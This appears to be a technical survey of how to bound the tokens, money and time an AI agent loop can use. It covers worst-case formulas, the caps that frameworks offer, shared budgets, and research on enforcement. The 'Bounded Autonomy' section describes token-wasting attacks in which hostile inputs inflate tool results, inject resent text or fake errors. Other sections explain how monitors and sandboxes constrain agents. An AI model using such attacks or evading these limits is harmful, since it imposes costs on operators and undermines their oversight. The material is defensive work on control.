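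## Bounding an agent's loop of model and tool calls in advance

The program that runs an agent is usually short. It sends the task to a language model, runs the tool calls in the model's reply, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again, until a reply contains no tool calls. This cycle is the *agent loop*, and one pass through it is a *turn*. A checker can read every line of the program, but the number of turns depends on the model's replies.

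Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent asked to fix failing tests. In its first turn, the agent runs the tests and finds three failures. It then reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests. In the fourth turn, it reports that they all pass. If the edit had broken something else, the same program might have run for 40 turns.

### What a checker can read from the code

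A single model call can have a known maximum cost. Suppose a provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A call with 5,000 input tokens and a cap of 1,000 output tokens costs at most 3 cents. This maximum holds only if the cap covers everything the model generates, including hidden reasoning, which some providers bill for but don't count towards the cap.

Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that providers report a call's token use only after the call returns, so a meter has to set aside the most the call could use beforehand. Khan (2026) describes in *Token Budgets* a library that does this and refuses any call the remaining budget can't cover. Its default method estimates the input's length in tokens from its length in bytes, and sets aside four to six times what the call actually uses. Counting with the provider's tokenizer is nearly exact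 but adds one to two seconds to each call.

A fixed sequence of calls is easy to bound. A program that calls a model once to draft a text, once to translate it and once to check it makes three calls whatever the replies are. In an agent loop, a sound checker has to allow for every possible reply, including a request for another tool call on every turn. Nothing is guaranteed to decrease from one turn to the next, so the loop has no ranking function. Even a perfectly predictable model would not solve this, because the agent's task could be to run an arbitrary machine and stop when it halts.

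The number of calls an agent makes can have a finite average but no maximum. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) analyses a simple case in which every call has the same chance p of ending the run, so the average number of calls is 1/p. If p is 1/10, the average is ten calls, but about 12% of runs take more than 20, and a run can exceed any fixed limit. A real agent's chance of finishing changes as it works, so even its average is hard to predict.

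### A worst-case formula

To get a bound, the operator has to put limits into the loop:

```
def agent(task):
    history = [cut(task, 5000)]
    for turn in range(20):
        reply = model(history, max_output=1000, timeout=60)
        if not reply.tool_calls:
            return reply.text
        results = run_tools(reply.tool_calls, timeout=30)
        history += [reply, cut(results, 2000)]
    return "out of turns"
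```

This is a clocked program that counts turns instead of steps. The function `cut` shortens a text to a given number of tokens, and the timeouts are in seconds. The 5,000 tokens must include the standing instructions and tool descriptions sent with every call.

The program resends the whole history each time, and each turn adds up to 1,000 tokens of output and 2,000 of tool results. The first call therefore has at most 5,000 input tokens, the second 8,000 and the twentieth 62,000. With K turns, a starting prompt of P tokens, and at most O output tokens and R tool-result tokens per turn, the totals are

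input ≤ K × P + (O + R) × K(K − 1)/2

output ≤ K × O.

In the example, the input is at most 20 × 5,000 + 3,000 × 190 = 670,000 tokens and the output at most 20,000. Together, these 690,000 tokens cost at most $2.31 at the prices above. If the model and tool calls run in sequence, they take at most 20 × (60 + 30) = 1,800 seconds.

The total input grows with the square of the number of turns because the program resends earlier text with each call. For example, it sends the first tool result again in each of the next 19 calls. Doubling the limit to 40 turns raises the maximum input to 2.54 million tokens, almost four times as much.

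An agent that kept only its starting prompt and the latest five turns would use at most 355,000 input tokens in 20 turns and 755,000 in 40, but it would lose all earlier turns. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a filter that can trim the history like this before each call. Anthropic's software instead summarises older messages when the history nears the limit of the *context window*, the most text a model can take in at once. Writing the summary also uses tokens, so a bound has to include them.

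The formula also depends on what the framework counts as a turn. Anthropic's cap counts only turns in which the model uses tools. A cautious certificate would therefore include a 21st call, with up to 65,000 input tokens, for the model's final answer.

### Sub-agents

Many agents can start other agents, each with its own loop. Suppose every agent may start three sub-agents in total, and the sub-agents may do the same, but the nesting stops after two levels. There are then at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 loops, which can use 13 × 690,000 = 8.97 million tokens and cost about $30. If only one agent works at a time, they need at most 23,400 seconds, or 6.5 hours. If each agent starts its three sub-agents together and waits for them, the maximum is 5,400 seconds. (The 30-second tool timeout can't apply to a call that starts a sub-agent, because the sub-agent may need half an hour.)

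A cap on how many sub-agents run at once doesn't bound the total number started. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code lets sub-agents nest three layers deep and run 20 at a time by default, but sets no limit on how many it can start over a session. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes another agent system in which each agent can have five active sub-agents by default, so it can start another whenever one finishes.

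If all the agents share one budget, operators can avoid multiplying the limit by the number of sub-agents. Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent hands out add up to no more than its own. Docker's *Budget*, part of the documentation for its agent software, explains that agents using the same named budget share a single total. If each sub-agent had its own allowance, a run could multiply its total use by starting more of them. A shared budget of one million tokens limits the whole group, however many agents there are and however deeply they nest.

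Docker checks the shared token budget only between turns, so a run can exceed it by the tokens used in the turn in progress. With 13 agents working at once, each could be making a last call of 63,000 tokens when the budget runs out, and the overshoot could reach 819,000 tokens. Khan's library prevents this by reserving each call's maximum before the call starts.

### Removing one cap at a time

The table shows what happens to the bounds for the 13 agents, working one at a time, if the operator removes a single cap. It assumes that the context window is a million tokens and that the provider doesn't let a call's input and output together exceed it.

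| Cap removed | Maximum tokens | Maximum time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.97 million | 6.5 hours |
| Turns per agent | No bound | No bound |
| Starting prompt, output or tool results | 260 million | 6.5 hours |
| Seconds per model call | 8.97 million | No bound |
| Seconds per tool call | 8.97 million | No bound |
| Depth of sub-agents | No bound | No bound |
| Sub-agents per agent | 111 billion | 9 years |

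Even without a limit on text length, the context window limits each of the 260 calls to a million tokens. The history grows with every turn, so filling the window could also end a loop that has no turn cap, but automatic summaries make room for the loop to continue.

The last row assumes that a request for a sub-agent takes at least 50 output tokens. An agent with 20,000 output tokens can then start at most 400 sub-agents, which gives 160,401 loops over the two levels. This bound no longer holds if an agent can write a script that starts sub-agents.

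A spending limit can replace the turn cap only if every turn adds to the recorded cost. Docker notes that a model with no listed price, such as one on the operator's own machine, adds nothing to that cost, so an agent using such a model could loop forever.

A certificate for an agent loop holds only if every component enforces its cap during the run. A checker can confirm that the loop has a limit of 20 turns and that each call requests at most 1,000 output tokens, but it can't confirm that the provider will stop at 1,000.

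The bound is also usually far above what an agent uses. An agent reaches 690,000 tokens only if it takes all 20 turns and uses its full allowance in each. Under the same caps, a four-turn run like Anthropic's example could use at most 42,000 tokens, 6% of the bound. When Ye and Tan gave agents up to 50,000 tokens for each of 70 programming problems, the agents used 3,461 on average.

Lowering the caps to match typical use would cut off some legitimate runs. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agent's token use on the same task can vary more than tenfold between runs. The paper presents a forecaster that updates its estimate as the run proceeds. Its forecasts could help an operator choose caps, but they don't guarantee that a run will stay below any particular number of tokens.

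### Which caps the frameworks provide

Developers usually build agents with a *framework*, a library that supplies the loop. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks and found that all of them offered caps on turns and time, but none had a spending limit. Anthropic's and Docker's frameworks, which were not among the eight, do have one. The table lists the main caps documented for five frameworks.

| Framework | On by default | Available if the operator sets it |
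|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Anthropic's Agent SDK | Sub-agent depth (3), sub-agents at once (20) | Turns, dollars |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns (10) | Seconds per tool call |
| LangGraph | Scheduler steps (25) | Model calls, tool calls |
| Docker Agent | No budget | Dollars, tokens, working time |
| OpenClaw | Sub-agent depth (5), active sub-agents per agent (5) | Seconds per sub-agent run |

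None of these defaults bounds tokens or spending by itself. Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in production but leaves both turns and spending unlimited unless the operator sets limits. OpenAI's *Runner* documentation says the turn cap is on by default, and a copy of the documentation for an earlier version, hosted by Tessl, gives the cap as 10 turns. But a cap of 10 turns bounds tokens only if the length of each turn is also limited.

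LangGraph's default limit of 25 is easy to misread because it counts "super-steps", according to LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, and one super-step can run many tools in parallel. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, started by nirgi, a user reported a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. A reply explained that each model call and each round of tools usually takes one step, so the run probably used about 35. By the same count, the default allows 12 model calls in a simple agent. LangGraph can also start parallel workers whose number isn't known until during the run, so a limit on steps alone doesn't bound the number of calls.

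Some caps reset: if a user's message is waiting when Anthropic's loop reaches its turn limit, the software begins a new turn for that message and restarts the count from zero. A Claude Code sub-agent that stops at its limit can also resume later. A certificate therefore also has to limit the number of messages and resumptions. Docker's budgets carry over between messages, but each new session gets a new budget.

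### Retries, parallel calls and unfinished jobs

Software often repeats a failed call automatically, and each attempt can use as much as the first. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, written for users of its workflow software, shows a setting that gives each step 30 seconds and at most three attempts. If every model and tool call in the 20-turn example could run three times, the time bound would rise from 1,800 to 5,400 seconds, plus any waiting between attempts. The token bound would rise to 2.07 million if the provider charged for failed model calls. Attempts made by different parts of the system multiply, so if a workflow manager tries a call three times and the library it uses tries three times on each attempt, the call can run nine times.

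Parallel calls can shorten a run, but they don't reduce its token use. Suppose the model can request four tools in one turn, and the 2,000-token cap applies to each result rather than to all four combined. Each turn can then add as many as 9,000 tokens to the history, and the maximum input over 20 turns rises from 670,000 tokens to 1.81 million.

Parallel agents can also overspend a shared budget by counting on the same money. If two agents both see $5 left, each may start a $4 call before the meter records the other's call. In Khan's tests, agents that shared a budget without coordinating exceeded it in all 30 runs, while agents with a properly locked counter never did.

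Khan's library, written in the programming language Rust, represents a budget as a value that a program can divide or hand over but not copy, so the compiler rejects any program that gives the same budget to two agents. The compiler thus certifies the budget accounting before the program runs, but enforcing the limit still requires a check before each call.

A timeout limits how long an agent waits for a tool, but the work the tool starts may run much longer. A tool can start a job on a rented server, return within a second and leave the job running for a week. Suppose an agent may start one such job per turn, on servers that cost $4 an hour. If the server provider stops every job after two hours, the jobs from 20 turns cost at most $160. Without that limit, their cost has no maximum, even if every tool call finishes on time.

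The same problem can arise on the agent's own machine. Claude Code's sub-agents can leave commands running after their turn ends, and OpenClaw warns that an attempt to cancel sub-agents may be incomplete. A certificate therefore has to cover everything the agent starts, and its limit must still apply after the agent stops.

Docker's time limit won't interrupt a model or tool call that has already begun, so one call that never returns can keep the run going forever. A model provider may also continue generating text, and charging for it, after the agent stops waiting. Khan notes that when a client cancels a reply partway through, the provider's usage report may never arrive. The operator should therefore count a cancelled call at its maximum cost until the bill shows the actual charge.

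### Code the agent writes during the run

An operator can't check a script before the agent writes it. The certificate for the 20-turn loop covers a script only as a tool call that lasts up to 30 seconds and returns up to 2,000 tokens. If the script has access to a model, it could make 1,000 calls in parallel during those 30 seconds. At 6,000 tokens each, those calls would use six million tokens, more than eight times the bound for the whole run. The script's model calls must therefore go through the same meter as the agent's.

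The operator can have a *loader* check each script just before it runs, as Linux does with eBPF programs. The loader is fixed code, so a checker can examine it in advance. The loader adds up the proven bounds of the scripts it has accepted and refuses any script that would take the total over the budget. Suppose the budget is ten million steps and the agent submits scripts like the earlier one that counts equal pairs, which takes at most 2,002,005 steps on a list of 1,000 items. The loader accepts four of them and refuses a fifth, because the total would be 10,010,025. The original certificate therefore covers all the scripts, even though nobody knew in advance what they would contain.

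Checking also takes time, and an agent could keep submitting scripts that the loader refuses. The loader therefore needs its own limits on the number of scripts it checks and the time it spends on each. It must also check the size of each script's input and any code that an accepted script produces.

The operator can also restrict the agent to a language in which the loader can find a bound for every script, or run the scripts under a meter. With a meter, the operator gives each script part of the remaining budget, so the total stays within budget even if the loader can't analyse the scripts.

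An operator can combine these methods. The loader first looks for a bound on the script's steps. If the bound fits the budget, the loader reserves that many steps so that the script can finish. If the loader can't find a bound, it runs the script under a meter with a smaller allowance. The agent can get a larger allowance by rewriting the script in a form the loader can check.

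## How budget enforcement has worked in agent systems

Much of the public evidence on agents that overspend comes from user complaints. Khan searched the issue trackers of 21 agent frameworks and confirmed 63 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran up unexpected costs. The largest loss, reported by one user, was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck repeatedly compressing its conversation history. In the framework Mastra, a second model that kept notes on the agent's work used up to two million tokens in one call.

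An operator can't estimate from these cases how often agents overspend. Khan began with GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars and kept those that offered a budget setting or had an issue about excessive costs. He then searched their issue trackers for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". This method finds failures but leaves out successful runs, which nobody has counted. Khan also says he found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but users have little reason to report an overrun that never happened.

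As a partial check, he selected 20 popular agent projects without using budget-related search terms and found relevant reports in 12 of them. This result is a share of projects, not runs, and only one person classified the reports.

Khan also sorted a larger set of 110 reports by cause. Some of these only pointed out or requested a missing feature. The largest groups were agents that kept retrying (27 reports) and costs that users couldn't see properly (22). In another 11, an agent handed work to several others, which multiplied the cost. A second person who sorted the same reports agreed with Khan only moderately, so these counts are rough.

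### A budget that the compiler won't copy

Khan's Rust library mainly prevents mistakes in sharing a budget between agents. It lets a program divide a budget but not copy it. If an agent with $1 gives 30 cents to a sub-agent, it keeps a new budget of 70 cents, and any later line that tries to spend the original dollar won't compile. Khan wrote nine programs that each misused a budget, and the compiler rejected all nine.

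The spending cap itself works at run time, when the library subtracts each call's estimated cost from the budget.

In Khan's test of agents sharing a budget, three agents called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), against an estimate of 31. He ran each version 30 times.

| How the agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls made | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
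| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Python counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three agents went ahead in every run before any of them had recorded its spending. A lock, which makes each agent check the balance and reserve its money in one uninterrupted action, prevented this in both Python and Rust.

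Khan had turned off the model's random sampling, so the 30 runs were close to one run repeated 30 times. They show how the mistake happens but don't measure how often it happens in practice.

A correct lock holds the budget just as well as Khan's library. The library's advantage is that a programmer who forgets the lock gets a compiler error before the program can overspend. For a single agent, which doesn't share its budget, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates matched the library, with no overruns in 30 runs. None of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue is written in Rust, so their developers would have to rewrite them in Rust to get the compiler's check.

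### The price of reserving in advance

Reserving money before a call works better than checking spending afterwards. Khan set a 2-cent cap on an agent that kept retrying a task and tested five existing kinds of limit, 30 times each. All five exceeded the cap every time, while his library, which reserves money before each call, never did. Three of the five, from LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, count steps or turns, which can cost any amount. The other two track money but check it only after a call returns, when the call that exceeds the budget has already run.

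A system can also stay within budget by doing no work. In a similar test with a cap of 0.54 cents, Khan's library blocked the first call to Claude Haiku 4.5 because its cost estimate for that call exceeded the cap, and it spent nothing.

Over 5,190 calls, the library's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. The median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very high estimates pulled up the average. A version that adjusts its estimates as it runs lowered the median to 2.1. The library returns the unused part of each reservation after the call, so the excess matters mostly when several calls run at once or the budget is nearly gone.

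Both effects appear in Khan's tests. With the locked counter, two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units, but their reservations totaled 62, so only one could run. In a separate trial, he added the library to Rig, a Rust agent framework, and gave an agent 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. A task cost about 0.18 cents on average, but the library reserved 5.64 times as much, or slightly over 1 cent. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks but was too little for a typical reservation.

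Underestimates are worse because the cap fails. When Khan simulated his method in Python with a cruder estimate, it exceeded the budget by 68% with Claude and 53% with a Llama model.

### Hidden reasoning and wrong usage reports

Khan excludes reasoning models from his guarantee because, he reports, their providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output cap doesn't cover.

Suppose a call is capped at 1,000 output tokens at $15 per million, so the library reserves 1.5 cents for the output. Khan estimates that hidden reasoning uses 5 to 50 times as many tokens as the visible output. If the answer takes 1,000 tokens and the reasoning takes 20 times as many, the output costs 31.5 cents.

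Some providers offer a separate limit on reasoning tokens, and the operator can add the cost of those tokens to the reservation. A limit of 1,024 tokens at the same price adds about 1.5 cents. If the provider's ordinary cap already includes reasoning, the original reservation is enough, so the operator needs to know what each cap covers.

The library also relies on the provider's report of what each call used to calculate how much money to return to the budget. Khan cites four issues about missing or wrong usage figures in the Pydantic AI framework. He simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that reported only half of the true cost, and 666 of them exceeded the budget. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every session exceeded the budget, by 138% on average. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every third call cut the average overrun to 23%.

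An operator can avoid this risk by never returning the unused part of a reservation. The budget then holds even if the usage reports are wrong, as long as the original estimates were high enough. But with the default estimates, the budget would run out about six times sooner.

### Contracts enforced between calls

Ye and Tan published Agent Contracts in January 2026, a few months before Khan's library. A contract has seven parts: the input, the required output, the tools and skills the agent may use, the resource limits, the time limit, the criteria for success, and the conditions that end the contract. A contract might limit the agent to 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5, and it ends when the agent reaches any one of these limits. Every contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled, so the operator knows when to release its resources.

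The agent sees its remaining budget in its prompt and can adjust its work, but enforcement doesn't depend on this. A separate monitor counts resource use after each action and stops the agent when it reaches a limit.

The monitor receives a call's token count only after the call ends, so it can't prevent a single large call from exceeding the budget, as Ye and Tan acknowledge. In one of their tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

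That test was one of 50 in which an agent divided up to 100,000 tokens among a researcher, an analyst and a writer. Ye and Tan report no violations of their rule that the three budgets may not add up to more than the total. The rule applies to the budgets assigned, so it can hold even when one agent overspends its share.

Ye and Tan's largest saving came from the test with programming problems mentioned earlier, in which one model wrote code and another reviewed it. With contracts, the agents used on average 90% fewer tokens than the 34,606 they used without them. But the contracts also cut the maximum number of rounds from six to three and changed the prompts. The reported variance is too small for any run under contract to have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so the 50,000-token limit never stopped a run, and the saving must have come from the other changes.

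The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems with contracts and 42 without. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the test was too small to show that contracts do no harm. In another test, on 50 logic puzzles, the same model's accuracy fell from 86% with a 90-second limit and moderate reasoning to 70% with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning.

Khan found that Agent Contracts can also refuse a call beforehand if its estimated cost is too high. With a cap of 2 cents, Agent Contracts, Khan's own library and a locked Python counter each allowed one call and refused the second.

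### Separate budgets for subtasks

Attackers can also make agents exceed their budgets. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, tested a defence against attackers who control what an agent reads and try to waste its tokens. Such an attacker might return a very large tool result, add text that the agent then resends with every call, or fake errors so that the agent keeps retrying.

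One system divides a task into subtasks before the agent starts, and the agent can't add more. Each subtask gets a budget only once, after the system confirms that the subtasks it depends on are complete. It confirms this using the application's own records, such as an order database, and not the agent's claims. The agent can't get a new budget by retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask.

Suppose a subtask has a budget of 60,000 tokens. Its first call has 20,000 input tokens and an output cap of 16,000, so the system reserves 36,000. The call uses 22,000, the other 14,000 return to the subtask, and 38,000 remain. The second call has 24,000 input tokens and the same output cap, so the system would have to reserve 40,000. It refuses the call because only 38,000 remain, even if the call would have used only 26,000.

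A budget has to cover the largest reservation as well as the tokens used. In one example, a subtask needed 62,000 tokens at the start to make two calls that would have used 48,000. Chen and colleagues calculated this starting amount for runs without attacks, set a budget near the top of the range, and added 2%. Once the system confirms that a subtask is complete, the subtask's unused tokens return to a common pool.

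The system reserves 10% of the whole task's tokens for recovering subtasks that run out, and allows at most three recovery attempts across all subtasks. It never refills this reserve, so an attacker can't gain extra tokens by causing more failures. Before a retry, the system checks which actions have already taken effect so that the agent doesn't, for example, repeat a payment.

Chen and colleagues ran 127 test tasks, mostly customer service, with and without this defence, using the same model and list of subtasks in both cases. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash, with each attack at its strongest.

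| Attack | Tokens per task without defence | Tokens per task with defence | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Four added texts of 128 KiB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of extra text | 912,800 | 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The defence added almost no overhead when there was no attack, and it saved the most when a single tool result was very large. It did little against false errors, partly because four false errors raised the undefended agent's token use by only about a fifth. Savings were similar with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

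Recovery was essential to these results. Across all attack strengths, the defended agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with recovery and 21% to 31% without it, depending on the type of attack. Strict budgets alone would have stopped the attacks from wasting tokens but would also have made most tasks fail.

The undefended agent had no token budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving a single overall cap or a simple limit on the length of tool results would have achieved. The attacks followed a fixed script that wasn't designed to get around the defence. The method suits tasks that an operator knows well enough to divide up in advance, measure in normal runs and check against reliable records. Research and programming tasks often don't meet these conditions.

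### A proof for every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to prove, before each tool call, that the call will stay within its limits. The idea comes from Necula's proof-carrying code, but each proof covers one action instead of a whole program. The agent can therefore choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, and never has to prove anything about its whole plan.

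The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the payment credentials and runs the tools. Each tool comes with a model that describes every state that could arise while the tool runs, including failures and partial results. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock generates a statement that everything the tool might do stays within the limits in every situation consistent with what the agent can see. The agent supplies a proof of this statement in Lean, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is valid.

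In the paper's main example, an agent may commit up to €2,000 for a family's trip. If it has already committed €900 and tries to book a hotel for at most €700, including fees, it has to prove that 900 + 700 is at most 2,000. A meter that knows the maximum price could make this comparison without a proof. Proofs are more useful when a call keeps incurring costs after it returns, such as one that starts a job on a rented server.

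#### A compute budget with running jobs

For services that charge by time, Ciliberto and colleagues advise keeping a margin and intervening before it runs out. The Airlock does this with a *control step* that runs repeatedly between the agent's calls. If waiting one more period is safe, the control step waits. Otherwise it takes corrective action or shuts the work down.

Suppose an agent has $100 and is running three jobs that each cost 10 cents a minute. The charging rate is then 30 cents a minute. If stopping the jobs takes up to five minutes, the Airlock needs a reserve of $1.50 to pay for the shutdown. The limit to enforce at every moment is therefore

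money spent + cost of shutting down ≤ $100.

If each wait lasts one minute, the control step can wait again only if there is room for another 30 cents, so only if the agent has spent at most $98.20. If it has spent exactly that, the total is at most $98.50 after the wait. The control step then starts the shutdown, which brings the total to at most $100. (This ignores the moment it takes to read the total.)

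Now suppose the agent has spent $95 and wants to start a fourth job. The job would raise the charging rate to 40 cents a minute and the shutdown reserve to $2. Starting it takes up to a minute, which adds at most 40 cents.

The three existing jobs keep charging while the agent looks for a proof and the Airlock checks it. The agent therefore has to state the maximum number of control steps that may pass before the call runs, and prove that the call is safe after any number of steps up to that maximum. If it allows ten one-minute steps, spending could reach $98 before the call, and the total would be $98 + $0.40 + $2 = $100.40, so no valid proof exists. If it allows five, the total is at most $96.50 + $0.40 + $2 = $98.90, and the agent can prove that the call is safe. The Airlock must then receive the request, check the proof and start the call before a sixth step passes.

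The Airlock runs only one operation at a time, so the control step can't shut anything down during a tool call. If the call that starts the fourth job hung for an hour, the four jobs could cost $24. The tool therefore needs a timeout, and its model must include all the charges that could build up before the timeout.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the limits hold at every moment for every agent, including a hostile one. For the compute budget, this depends on several assumptions about the tools and the billing:

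- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof covers.
- The tool models include everything the tools can do, including charges for calls that fail or never finish.
- The server provider charges no more than the stated rate, and every job stops within five minutes of the request.
- The recorded spending is never lower than the true amount.
- The agent can't reach the servers or the account except through the Airlock.

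For payments, the Airlock has to record each order before sending it, because the provider may charge the account before replying. The Airlock also has to keep the record if the request times out. The provider must never charge more than the order allows.

The agent's own thinking needs a separate budget. Ciliberto and colleagues allow a contract to give the agent a direct connection to its model provider, and calls over that connection carry no proofs, so an agent could spend any number of tokens looking for a proof that doesn't exist. The paper mainly contributes theorems and a Lean implementation, so it is still unclear how often agents would find the proofs they need and how many tokens they would use.

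### What each system proves, counts and trusts

The table compares how the four systems handle a budget.

| System | Proved or checked beforehand | Counted during the run | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Budgets (Khan) | The program never copies or reuses a budget | The estimated and reported cost of each call | The cost estimates, the provider's prices, output caps and usage reports |
| Agent Contracts (Ye and Tan) | The budgets handed out don't exceed the total | Tokens, calls, time and money after each action | The usage reports, and a monitor that sees every action |
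| Bounded Autonomy (Chen and colleagues) | Earlier subtasks are complete before the next gets its budget | Reserved and used tokens, calls and time | The system that runs the subtasks, the application's records, the provider's output caps and usage reports |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts (Ciliberto and colleagues) | The control step always keeps the limits, and so does each tool call | Whatever the contract limits, such as money spent and time | The proof checker, the tool models, the sandbox and the provider's limits on charges |

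None of these systems proves from the agent's code how much compute or time a whole run will use. Khan's compiler check comes closest to a certificate issued before the run, but it contains no numbers. Proof-Carrying Contracts has numbers in its proofs, but the agent produces these proofs one call at a time during the run, except for those about the control step.

All four also need an outside party to limit or correctly report the cost of a single call, and they respond differently when that fails. If a provider reports that a call used more than its reservation, Chen and colleagues' system ends the run, while Ye and Tan's monitor adds the excess to the total and may block the next call. If the provider bills more than it reports, neither of these systems nor Khan's library can detect the overrun. For Proof-Carrying Contracts, an unexpected charge means that a tool model or spending record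 was wrong, so the theorem no longer applies.
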